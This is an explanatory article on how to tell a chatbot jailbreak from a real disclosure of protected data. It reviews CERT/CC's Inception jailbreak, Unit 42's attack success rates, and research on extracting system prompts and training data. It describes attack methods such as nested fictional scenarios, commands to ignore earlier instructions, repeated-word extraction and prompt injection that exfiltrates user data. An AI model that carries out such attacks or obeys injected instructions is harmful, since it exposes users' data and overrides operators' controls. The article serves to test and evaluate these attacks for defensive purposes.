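# Validating AI security findings: telling a safety-filter bypass from a disclosure of protected data

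## What is the difference between bypassing a safety filter and disclosing protected data?

A security report about a chatbot often consists of a conversation in which the model printed something it should have withheld. Validating the report means working out whether that text proves a safety-filter bypass, a data disclosure, or both. A safety-filter bypass, or jailbreak, is an input that makes a model produce content that its safety training or filters exist to block. A data disclosure is the delivery, by any route, of protected data, meaning real information that the recipient has no right to see. Language models also make things up, so a password or customer list in the output may not be real, in which case the output discloses no data.

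In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The note describes two techniques that worked, with almost the same wording, on many commercial chatbots. The first, which its finder named Inception, asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then builds a second scenario inside it, where the model answers as though it had no safety rules. The second asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary questions and illicit ones. CERT/CC listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot as vulnerable to both, and Meta AI as vulnerable to Inception.

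CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". It added that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware, and that their spread across so many services raised the risk.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the chatbot of that name, accepted that the safety filter had been bypassed but denied that protected data had been disclosed. It wrote that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received were "hallucinations of the large model and do not constitute actual information leakage". It therefore regarded the report as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture.

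CERT/CC published nothing that would settle whether DeepSeek was right. CERT/CC's own description covers only illicit content, and only DeepSeek's reply mentions the supposed leak. The note includes neither the example itself nor a copy of DeepSeek's real instructions to compare it with. DeepSeek was best placed to know the answer, but it also gained the most from the answer it gave. The six other vendors in the note's vendor section gave CERT/CC no statement.

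The resulting CERT/CC record contradicts itself about DeepSeek. Its description lists DeepSeek among the services that Inception affects, but its vendor section marks DeepSeek "Not Affected". The machine-readable version has the same contradiction between its text and its status field, which lists DeepSeek as known not to be affected. CERT/CC explains there that it supports only two status values, known to be affected and known not to be affected. Security software that read only the status field would treat DeepSeek as not vulnerable to Inception, which is more than DeepSeek claimed.

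### Two protections, and what a model reads

Developers commonly use two methods to keep a chatbot off forbidden subjects. Safety training uses examples and feedback to adjust the model until it tends to refuse certain requests. Filters are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Both mainly restrict content, so instructions for making a nerve agent are off limits no matter who asks.

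Whether a disclosure breaches confidentiality depends on who receives the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information from unauthorized access and disclosure. A payroll clerk may read a payroll file, but showing it to almost anyone else is a breach. The permission boundary separates what a given user or program may read or do from what it may not. A chat transcript rarely shows where that boundary is, so a tester who wants to prove a disclosure needs facts about the recipient as well as the text.

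NIST lists the two failures as separate attacker goals. "Misuse enablement" means getting around the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. "Privacy compromise" means gaining unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of the system, such as its training data or the documents it can consult. Many of the same techniques serve both goals, according to NIST, so the name of a technique doesn't reliably show what an attacker achieved.

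A model's answer can draw on information from several parts of its input. The operator, the company that deploys the chatbot, usually writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that precede the user's messages and that users do not normally see. In NIST's example, the system prompt gives the model the role of a concise financial assistant. Many products also search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Others let the model call tools, for instance to read email or query a database, and feed the results back to it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the documents, web pages and tool results. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on,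 but models do not reliably make this distinction.

Prompt injection exploits that weakness with untrusted text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The attacker may type the text directly or plant it in a web page or email that the model later reads for someone else. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism. Making a translation tool write computer code is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, since it breaks only the application's own rules. If a model has no system prompt, getting forbidden content from it is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. An attack can fit either definition whether or not anyone received protected data.

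### Where the text in an answer can come from

A suspicious passage in an answer can have six origins, and some of them rule out a disclosure.

- Training data. Models can reproduce stretches of what they learned from, including email addresses and telephone numbers. This is a disclosure if the text is private and genuine. It is no disclosure if the text sits on a public web page. NIST also warns that a model may attach a real detail to the wrong person.
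- The system prompt. If the text is genuine, the user has seen something the operator meant to hide. How much that matters is disputed. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of risks in language-model applications, advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret at all. On this view the danger lies in what they put into it, such as passwords, or in relying on it to do the job of access control.
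- Retrieved documents or tool results. Here everything turns on the permission boundary. An assistant that quotes a file which the user could have opened anyway has disclosed nothing.
- Another user's session. This is a disclosure in nearly every case, since one customer has no business reading another's conversation.
- The user's own input. Testers sometimes supply a name or half a document and then take its return as a leak. Handing people their own words discloses nothing to them, though an injected instruction that sends those words to a third party certainly does.
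- Invention. Invented output, or hallucination, is plausible text that matches no real record. It can mislead or defame, but it discloses nothing.

The conversation alone rarely shows where the model's output came from. An invented customer list can look the same as a leaked one, and if the model is asked whether the list is real, its answer also needs checking.

Testers therefore compare the suspected leak with ground truth, an independent record such as the operator's actual customer table. If they control the system, they can plant a canary in the data beforehand. A canary is a unique, harmless marker whose appearance elsewhere proves where the text came from. NIST credits Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration of training-data extraction from a generative language model. They inserted canaries into the training data and measured how readily the model reproduced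 them. Testers can also use a negative control to avoid reporting a leak that didn't happen, by running the same test on a system that holds no secret and checking whether it still appears to show a leak. If a prompt produces an "internal configuration" from a model that has none, getting one from a commercial product with the same prompt is weak evidence of a leak.

A finding must also be exploitable, meaning that a realistic attacker can use the flaw to cause a stated harm in the system as deployed. Exploitability does not require a victim. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* reports a flaw in ChatGPT's web version that let a shared link run hostile code in a visitor's logged-in session and copy that person's private chats. Researchers from a group called Parameter Labs showed that the attack worked using only their own test accounts, without exposing any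 ordinary user, and OpenAI rated the flaw critical.

### Four combinations

Some of the clearest disclosures of protected data involve no jailbreak or clever prompting. *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users* (Bouman, 2025) describes a flaw that the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found while studying how Meta AI lets users edit a prompt and regenerate the result. Meta's servers gave each edited prompt and its answer a number. When Hodkasia changed the number in his browser's traffic, the servers returned somebody else's prompt and answer, because they never checked whether he was authorized to see them. He reported the flaw on 26 December 2024, and Meta fixed it within a month and paid him $10,000. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Safety training would not have prevented the disclosure, because the flaw was in the servers and not the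 model.

The same goes for the ChatGPT outage of March 2023, which OpenAI traced to a bug in an open-source library, redis-py. The bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*, it may also have revealed the personal data of 1.2% of subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Plus service, including names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of credit cards.

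302.ai is a service that gives customers access to many different models. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that in August 2026, researchers from the news site Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs in a 302.ai cloud storage folder that anyone on the internet could open without an account or password.

A single attack can also involve both a bypass and a disclosure. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found a way to make ChatGPT send a user's data to an outsider through covert internet look-ups. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes the method as prompt injection combined with a bypass of built-in guardrails. OpenAI patched the flaw on 20 February 2026. This is a somewhat loose example of a safety-filter bypass, because the guardrails seem to have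 controlled how data could leave the system more than which subjects ChatGPT would discuss.

| | No protected data disclosed | Protected data disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter bypassed | Inception used on DeepSeek, if DeepSeek's account is right: a jailbreak that yields an invented "system prompt" | The ChatGPT flaw that TechRadar describes: an injection gets past guardrails and can send a user's data to an outsider |
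| Safety filter not bypassed | An imagined shop chatbot with no access to customer records: a user asks politely for the customer list, and the model makes up names | The Meta AI flaw that Bouman describes: a changed number brings back another user's prompt and answer |

In the bottom-left cell, the model has only produced false text, but the screenshot may be the most frightening of the four, and a hurried reviewer can badly misjudge it. In the top-left cell, a tester who has just watched a model break its safety rules is inclined to believe whatever it prints next, but the bypass is not evidence that the output is true. A model playing a character with no restrictions may well invent the secrets that such a character would reveal.

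The table sorts findings by type, not by severity. A jailbreak that yields working help with a weapon may be far more serious than a leak that discloses a chat title. Vendors have their own rules for rating severity, and under those rules the two types of finding often go to different teams.

### A test that scored both

Most studies measure how often only one of these two kinds of attack succeeds. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measures both. Its results are from 10 November 2024 and the products have changed since, but its design is still instructive.

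Unit 42 took 17 text-generating products from a list of the 50 most popular generative AI websites and tested each through its ordinary web page, with its default model. It set eight goals. Five were safety violations: self-harm, malware, hateful content, indiscriminate weapons and criminal activity. The other three were leaks, of the system prompt, of training data and of personal data. Against each goal it tried six single-turn strategies, which need one message, and two multi-turn strategies, which build up over a conversation. Every strategy had five prompts, and the testers ran each prompt five times. They then read the answers by hand and worked out the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful:

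attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

For each goal, that meant 2,550 single-turn attempts and 850 multi-turn attempts across the 17 products.

| Goal | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (highest of the five safety goals) | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Criminal activity (lowest of the five) | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| System prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
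| Personal data | about 0% | 0% |

The success rates for eliciting forbidden content and leaking data differ widely, and a single "jailbreak success" rate would have hidden the difference. Multi-turn strategies roughly doubled the success rate for forbidden content but did not increase it for leaks. Skill at getting a model to produce forbidden content evidently does not carry over to extracting data from it.

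Part of the gap comes from the mix of attacks, however. The 1.6% for system prompts is an average over six single-turn strategies, and only one of them worked, a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, which succeeded 9.9% of the time. Comparing the most successful attack for each target is fairer, and it still shows a gap, though a smaller one than the averages suggest. Wrapping the request in a story succeeded 73.9% of the time for malware, while the best attack on system prompts succeeded 9.9% of the time and the best attack on training data 2.4%.

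Averages can also hide a serious weakness in one product. The 2.4% is the success rate of a trick in which the user asks the model to repeat a single word or letter thousands of times, until it starts reciting memorised text. Each strategy had 425 attempts per goal (25 on each of 17 products), so 2.4% is about ten successes. Unit 42 found only one product still vulnerable to the trick. If all ten successes came from the 25 attempts on that product, the attack worked there about 40% of the time, while the overall table shows 0.4%.

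The low leak rates in Unit 42's test are not enough to support its conclusion that current models have robust protections against data leakage. Once a model stops refusing, it can write malware from its general knowledge of programming, but it can disclose a particular person's record only if it has access to that record. Unit 42 describes no connected mailboxes or customer files in its set-up, so a rate near zero may mean that there was little to find. Applying that rate to an office assistant with access to a company's email would be a mistake.

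*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent numbers for forbidden content, from a different kind of test. It used only single-turn attacks on eight models with publicly available weights. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the harmful requests were undisguised to 18.65% when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. The undisguised requests provide a baseline, which Unit 42 did not report, and show that more than half of the 18.65% can be explained without the jailbreak. The benchmark excludes system-prompt extraction, so it gives no newer leak rate to compare with the older one. Its privacy category measures whether an answer would materially help someone violate privacy, so a model could fail it without revealing any real person's data.

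Success rates from different studies also aren't directly comparable, because the studies define success differently. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates claimed in earlier papers, partly, they say, because the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some researchers count any response that isn't a refusal, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

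The definition of success matters even more for leaks, because a convincing answer may be false. Unit 42 checked one of its training-data successes by following a web address that the model had produced with the text. The address led to a page about strings on MathPlanet, a site that teaches mathematics. This is good evidence that the text was real. But anyone could read it online, so the example is a genuine extraction and not a disclosure of protected data. Unit 42 does not describe checking its other training-data successes, or comparing the system prompts with the operators' originals. Some of the successes behind the 9.9% may therefore be inventions like those DeepSeek said it had found.

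## Is a leaked system prompt real or invented?

DeepSeek dismissed its supposed system prompt as a hallucination, and outsiders had no copy of the real one to compare it with. Most people who report a leaked prompt cannot verify it either, because the text reads like an operator's instructions but only the operator has the original.

A language model can produce a plausible system prompt whether or not it has a real one to copy. It generates words that fit the conversation so far, and system prompts are easy to imitate because they follow a pattern: a name and a role, a tone of voice, a list of forbidden subjects, perhaps an output format. Plenty of real ones circulate online, so models have very likely been trained on them. A model can also take behavior it learned in training, such as declining to write malware, and restate it as rules when a user asks for them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito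 (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, point out that models can write prompts about as good as human ones, so an attacker still has to check whether an extracted prompt is the real one.

The way a tester asks can make invention more likely. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a software agent that tries different techniques to get models to reveal their system prompts. The technique it used most asks the model to reflect on the values and guidelines that shape its behaviour, and a model with no system prompt could answer that from its training. Against GPT-5.2-codex, an OpenAI model for programming, the agent needed eleven turns. In the last few, it asked for a filled-in template, presented as a fictional example, and the model supplied one. Zheng and colleagues count this as an extraction, although they had no copy of OpenAI's instructions to compare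 it with.

### Five kinds of proof, from strongest to weakest

The best way to check whether a leaked system prompt is real is to compare it with the operator's own text, in the version that was running when the tester asked. The comparison has to focus on details the model could not have guessed, such as tool names and unusual numbers or wording, because a paragraph about being helpful and honest will match almost any company's prompt.

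A suspected leak can also be compared with a published prompt. xAI posts the system prompt for Grok on GitHub, and a version of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude 3 became public in March 2024. But operators keep changing their prompts, which makes the comparison harder. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3's prompt in Spanish, French and Portuguese, translated the results back into English, and got nearly the same text each time. That text lacked three sentences from the published version and had one extra sentence. They think Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, but the agreement between languages doesn't establish it, because the model could have skipped the same three sentences every time.

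A mismatch with a published prompt is weak evidence that a leaked prompt was invented, because copies of the same prompt can differ widely. *AISPA* (2026), a study that audits system prompts on users' behalf, compared leaked prompts across public collections. Its copy of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1% with another collection's, which the study attributes to different extraction dates and tools. Its copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, compared with 237,000 in a collection that included the full tool definitions.

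Some products store their instructions in the software that users install, where a tester can read them. This is almost as reliable as getting the text from the operator, because the model cannot influence the wording. The tester still does not know whether the vendor's servers add anything to these instructions.

The fourth kind of proof is behavioural. If an extracted rule is real, the product should follow it, and a test can show that it doesn't. In *Exposing Microsoft Copilot's Hidden System Prompt*, Goldberg tested a text that researchers at the security company Knostic had obtained from Copilot in Latin. According to the text, Copilot must not claim that conversations are private and should send users to Microsoft's privacy statement. When the researchers asked about confidentiality, Copilot did so. Goldberg also reports that Copilot obeyed a rule against confirming whether it was the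 "Pro" version, but the text printed in the post doesn't include that rule.

These predictions could not prove much, because a large company's chatbot might well refer privacy questions to the privacy statement without being told to. A better test would be to pick a rule that the model is unlikely to follow by default, then put the same question to the product and to the same model without the product's instructions. If both give the same answer, that answer is not evidence for the rule.

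The researchers also asked Copilot to translate the Latin into English, and it began, stopped and erased what it had written. Goldberg takes this as a strong sign that the text was sensitive. Whether the erasure shows this depends on how the filter works. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blanks any answer sharing five consecutive words with the real prompt, and an erasure by that type of filter would confirm a match. A filter that reacts to anything resembling a system prompt would erase an invented one just as readily. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by asking Copilot to translate a fake prompt they had written themselves. Goldberg concedes that the text may contain hallucinations or be only one part of a larger prompt.

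Agreement across repeated extractions is the weakest of the five, and the most common. *AISPA* reports that maintainers of the public collections said they extract a prompt several times in separate chats to see whether it stays the same, then judge whether it is coherent and plausible for the product. These checks catch a model that invents a different prompt each time, but not one that repeats the same plausible invention.

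A current date in the extracted text can be better evidence than agreement alone. The texts that Zhang and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT and Claude 3 both included one, and Claude's also gave the weekday. A model cannot learn today's date from its training, so a correct date must have come from its input, though the sentences around it could still be invented.

### How agreement became a measurement

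The idea of using agreement systematically as evidence goes back to Zhang and colleagues in 2023. They set up services whose prompts they knew, attacked them as an outsider would, and measured how often they could tell a real extraction from a false one.

1. Ask many times. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Each hidden prompt therefore received 105 requests, each in a fresh conversation. For prompts hidden behind GPT-4 itself, they saved money by using only the 15 most effective requests.
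2. Train a classifier. Using a separate set of prompts for development, they joined all the extractions of one prompt together in random order. They then trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to estimate what share of the true prompt's words appeared in the extraction that came first. They used 16,000 training examples, many of them reshufflings of the same extractions.
3. Score each extraction of an unknown prompt in the light of the others. If eᵢ is one extraction, f the classifier's estimate and π a random ordering of the rest, the score is the average P(eᵢ) = E_π[f(eᵢ | π(eⱼ≠ᵢ))]. In practice they averaged over eight orderings.
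4. Keep the extraction with the highest score as the guess, and treat the score as the confidence that it is right.

They counted a guess as right if it contained at least 90% of the true prompt's words in order. By that standard, they recovered most prompts from each of the 11 models they tested, from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B to 95.2% for the largest Llama-2 model. Precision, the share of confident guesses that were right, is more relevant here. When the score exceeded 90%, precision was above 90% on every set of test prompts for the models they highlight, except Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

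This is real validation, because Zhang and colleagues checked their classifier against the true prompts. But the classifier only learned to tell good copies from bad ones, because every service they tested had a prompt to copy.

The method's precision depends on which systems the tester examines. Suppose it gives confident guesses for 80 services that have system prompts, and 72 are right, a precision of 90%. If the tester also tries 100 models with no system prompt, and 30 of them invent one consistently enough to get a confident score, those 30 guesses are all wrong and precision falls to 72 out of 110, or 65%. The 30 is hypothetical, and nobody has published the real figure for this method.

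The same point can be put as a formula. How far agreement should raise a tester's confidence depends on how often inventions agree too:

odds that the text is genuine, after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if genuine) ÷ P(agreement if invented)

If genuine prompts produce agreement 95% of the time and invented ones do so 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that a prompt is genuine by 9.5. If invented prompts produce agreement 90% of the time, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.06, which is hardly worth the effort. A negative control on a model with no system prompt would estimate how often invented prompts agree.

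The experiment's age also limits how far its results apply to current products. Its hidden prompts were mostly short instructions for one task, and one source excluded conversations longer than 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a production prompt of 100,000 characters, a model has far more opportunity to copy some passages and invent others.

### A 100% success rate

Zheng and colleagues applied the agreement test on a larger scale and dropped the trained classifier. They reached 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and allowed their agent 20 attempts on each. They turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how closely two answers A and B pointed in the same direction:

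similarity(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) ÷ (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

They calculated this for repeated uses of one technique and for answers to different techniques, then averaged the two results into a consistency score. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction. All 41 models passed, so the abstract claims "full or near-complete system prompt recovery".

The 100% figure depends heavily on the threshold Zheng and colleagues used. At 0.80, 73.2% of the models pass, and at 0.85 only 46.3% do. They say they chose 0.7 by looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, but without the real prompts they could not know which attempts had succeeded. Their reporting is also confusing. In a note on the full results, they say they recorded the repeat-the-same-technique figure for two models, yet they list one for all 41.

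The paper does check some extractions against ground truth, and these checks are its best evidence. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes, and reproduced its policy tags and product details. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, delegates some jobs to subagents that have their own prompts. For the subagent that explores files, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the text Piebald AI had recovered from the installed software, and both contained the same strict ban on creating, changing or deleting files. The extraction from Google's Gemini CLI, whose prompt is readable in its source code, scored 0.872, while the one from OpenAI's Codex CLI, also open source, scored only 0.671.

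Three of those four are finished products that certainly had a system prompt, whereas the 41 models may not have had one. A developer who calls a model through an interface like OpenRouter normally writes the system prompt and can leave it blank. There was then nothing to extract unless the model's developer or host had quietly added text, as happened with Grok. But 23 of the 41 models had publicly available weights, which anyone can run, and another six were community-modified versions. Some of these may have carried a short default instruction. Zheng and colleagues do not establish which models had a prompt, and they report no negative control on a model known to have none.

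The paper's own description of its results makes this omission hard to excuse. It classes only Grok's extraction, 2% of the total, as verbatim. Another 29% had detailed structure, and 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. To illustrate its similarity score, the paper compares two answers in which a model says who created it, calls itself helpful and honest, and says it declines harmful requests. The answers score 0.891, which the paper calls a successful extraction "with high confidence", but most chatbots could produce both from training alone.

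Zheng and colleagues also argue that the extracted prompts look right because they follow the structure other researchers have documented in production prompts, but an invented prompt would follow that structure too.

#### Wrong developers and passing scores

Eleven of the 41 models in the study, or 26.8%, named the wrong developer. Six never gave the right one, however the agent asked. Baidu's ERNIE model gave its developer as "OpenCore AI", and ByteDance's UI-TARS gave Alibaba Cloud. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to contamination, meaning that the models had learned from text generated by other companies' models.

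That explanation is probably right, and it counts against their method. Baidu would hardly instruct ERNIE to say that OpenCore AI made it, so that part of the answer didn't come from a genuine prompt. ERNIE still passed with a score of 0.746, and the other ten passed too. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek in response to three techniques, OpenAI in response to another and StepFun in response to a fifth, yet it passed with 0.770. Models could therefore pass with false answers that were consistent, and also with answers that contradicted one another about who had built the model.

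A wrong developer name proves that text with a passing score can include invented details. The rest of the text may still be real, because a real prompt might leave out the developer and the model might fill the gap.

Zheng and colleagues have an answer to some of this. In tests with known prompts, they found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real text. This suggests that when a prompt exists, more consistent answers tend to be more accurate. It cannot show how a model behaves when no prompt exists. And a high correlation is compatible with consistency being much higher than accuracy, as it seems to be when their two sets of results are put side by side:

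| Model | Consistency of answers, real prompt unknown | Similarity to the true text, known prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |

The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and even the scores in the right-hand column may be too high. According to an appendix, Zheng and colleagues wrote these known prompts from the "identity and guidelines" they had earlier extracted from the same models, so each model received a text resembling what it already tended to say about itself. A model that ignored the prompt and repeated its usual self-description could still have scored well. Measuring how well would require a run without the prompt.

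Zheng and colleagues planted secrets, such as fake access keys, in the prompts in earlier versions of the experiment. These would have worked as canaries and made for a sharper test, but they were dropped because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts. Their rarity is a fair reason to drop them if the aim is to imitate real deployments. The difficulty of extracting them suggests that the agent was often getting the gist of a prompt without its exact contents, and the gist is the part a model can most easily make up.

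Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that, for models without a public prompt, the consistency score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". The main result therefore shows only that 41 models gave fairly similar answers when the agent asked about their instructions in different ways.

Zheng and colleagues could easily have run a control by setting up one of the open models on their own machine with an empty system prompt and using the same agent on it. They could also have compared answers from unrelated models. If ERNIE's description of its rules resembles Phi-4's about as closely as it resembles ERNIE's own second attempt, the score reflects the genre of the text rather than a particular prompt.

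### High similarity, opposite meaning

Having the true prompt does not settle the matter if the comparison itself is poor. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, show this with a single instruction. The original tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary of scheduled events. One candidate extraction repeats the sentence almost word for word but tells the agent to *refuse* to do each of these things. The other is a faithful paraphrase in a different format, telling the agent to retrieve future appointments from the calendar and produce a short overview. Four common measures all prefer the sentence with the opposite meaning:

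| Measure | Opposite meaning | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The ROUGE-L calculation shows how this happens. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words and the refusing version has 28. They share 21 in order, because only "should" drops out. The score is twice the shared number divided by the total, or 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. The three added "refuse to" phrases reverse the instruction, but they lower the score no more than any other six added words would.

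The 90% rule that Zhang and colleagues used is even more lenient, since it measures only how much of the original appears in the guess. Here that is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%, so the refusing sentence would count as a successful extraction. In a milder example from their paper, a prompt told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess left out "or equal to" and still scored 90.9%. A behavioural test using exactly 0.5 would reveal the error, because the two rules give different answers for that number.

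BERTScore compares word embeddings and still scores the wrong sentence higher, so using embeddings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues recommend comparing whole texts and counting how many structural keywords, such as tool names, roles and rules, an extraction recovers. They don't report either measure for the calendar sentences. A keyword count might not help, because the refusing version also contains "calendar", "meetings" and "summary".

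The paper's other results show that both recommended measures, keyword recovery and whole-text similarity, can mislead. On a test prompt for a warehouse stock-control chatbot, ExtraHerO, the extraction method that Li and colleagues propose, recovered 100% of the keywords and scored 85.24% on whole-text similarity. It also added duties that were not in the original, including supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance. The keyword score does not penalize additions. For the same prompt, an older method produced a blank stock report in which the model said it lacked the information to answer, yet this output scored 82.91% on similarity. The report revealed the format that the prompt required, but it was not a copy of the prompt.

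On a phone-operating agent called MobileAgent, the same older method reached 74.38% similarity but recovered no keywords. Li and colleagues used a different embedding from Zheng and colleagues, so their similarity figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a similarity of about 0.7 can evidently mean only that two texts are on the same subject.

### Does the extracted text help an attacker?

A different way to judge an extraction is by what someone can do with it. Li and colleagues define its adversarial utility as the change in a later attack's success rate:

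adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

Their later attack on chatbots used prompt injection to try to make GPT-4o print a fixed phrase. It succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% with one that ExtraHerO had recovered, so the utility was 63.34 percentage points. They ran the same comparison with five other extraction methods.

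| Source of the extracted prompt | Keywords recovered | Later attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| Direct request | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

In the second row, output2prompt recovered almost none of the real prompts' keywords, yet using its text raised the success rate by 27.34 points. Genuine content can't explain much of that increase. Li and colleagues also changed the attack's wording, which is a more likely explanation. Without an extracted prompt, the attack bluntly ordered the model to ignore its earlier instructions, while the version with one asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement and then supplied the extracted text. The measured utility therefore combines the effect of knowing the prompt with the effect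 of asking more politely.

Comparing ExtraHerO with output2prompt removes the difference in wording and leaves a gap of 36 points. Accurate information may well account for some of that gap, although the texts also differed in length and style. A cleaner experiment would keep the new wording and insert an invented prompt for an unrelated product. Printing a harmless phrase is also a modest success and discloses nobody's data.

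The measure is more convincing for agents that operate software, because there the attack needs the name of a real action. Li and colleagues used the extracted prompts to find an action that would end or derail the agent's task, then told the agent to perform it. An invented name would be useless, so a successful call is good evidence that the name was real. They used a recovered command for opening tabs to send an agent called Browser Use to a page they controlled. However, Browser Use's code is public, so an attacker could have looked the command up.

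### What a genuine prompt proves

If the operator confirms every word of a leaked system prompt, the tester has shown that the product reveals its instructions to users. That is a real finding, but it doesn't show that the instructions were sensitive. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and anyone can read the prompts for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI in their source code, so an attacker who extracts them learns nothing that isn't already public.

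Other operators have more to lose from a leak. Zhang and colleagues note that people buy and sell prompts, and that some products differ from the underlying model mainly in their prompt. A competitor who copies such a prompt takes something of commercial value. Zheng and colleagues add that an attacker can learn from a prompt which exceptions a model makes to its refusals, and use them to plan a jailbreak. They nonetheless advise defenders, as OWASP does, not to rely on keeping system prompts secret. Vendors disagree about whether a prompt leak is a vulnerability.

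If the prompt contains a password, an access key or a customer's details, the leak discloses protected data, even if the model garbled every other line. These items are also easier to verify than the text around them. The operator can look up customer details in its own records, and can check whether a key exists and what it gives access to. If the key exists, the operator should replace it.

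## Did the personal data come from the training set or from a guess?

An operator can check a leaked customer record against its own database. Text that a model learned in training is harder to check, because the developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. Suppose a chatbot with no connected files gives out a stranger's phone number. The model may have learned the number from a web page or made it up, and a made-up number can still belong to someone.

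### How a model comes to repeat its training text

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, adjusting it to reduce its errors. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model that had stored every document word for word would make no errors, so training rewards some storage. Researchers call this storage "memorisation" and getting the text back out "extraction".

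A model's average error doesn't show whether it has memorised particular passages. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had only about 10% lower error on its training text than on new text, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact training passages from the model.

Some memorisation is harmless. GPT-2 completed a San Francisco street address with a correct postcode, but that postcode presumably appears on many web pages. Carlini and colleagues therefore count the training documents that contain a string. They call the string *k*-eidetic memorised if the model can produce it and at most *k* documents contain it. A home phone number with *k* = 1 is far more worrying than a postcode with *k* = 10,000.

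Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured what makes extraction likelier. They used seven open models whose training data included emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that the models had certainly seen. Then they collected 315,000 outputs and counted how many of those details appeared. Repetition mattered most:

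| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Each time a string is repeated in the training data, the model becomes more likely to reproduce it. An address in an email signature, for instance, recurs in every message and every quoted reply.

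Larger models can store more text. In one family of models that differed only in size, a model about nine times larger produced about 40 times as many real addresses (263 per run, compared with 6).

A known prefix, the words that came just before a record in the training data, can also help, because a model's predictions depend on the preceding text. GPT-J, the largest of the seven models, produced 180 real phone numbers per run when given the first twelve words of real emails, compared with 76 when given a blank email header. The prefix made little difference for email addresses (413 against 374), probably because a blank header already looks like the start of the emails in the training data.

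### Why the right format proves little

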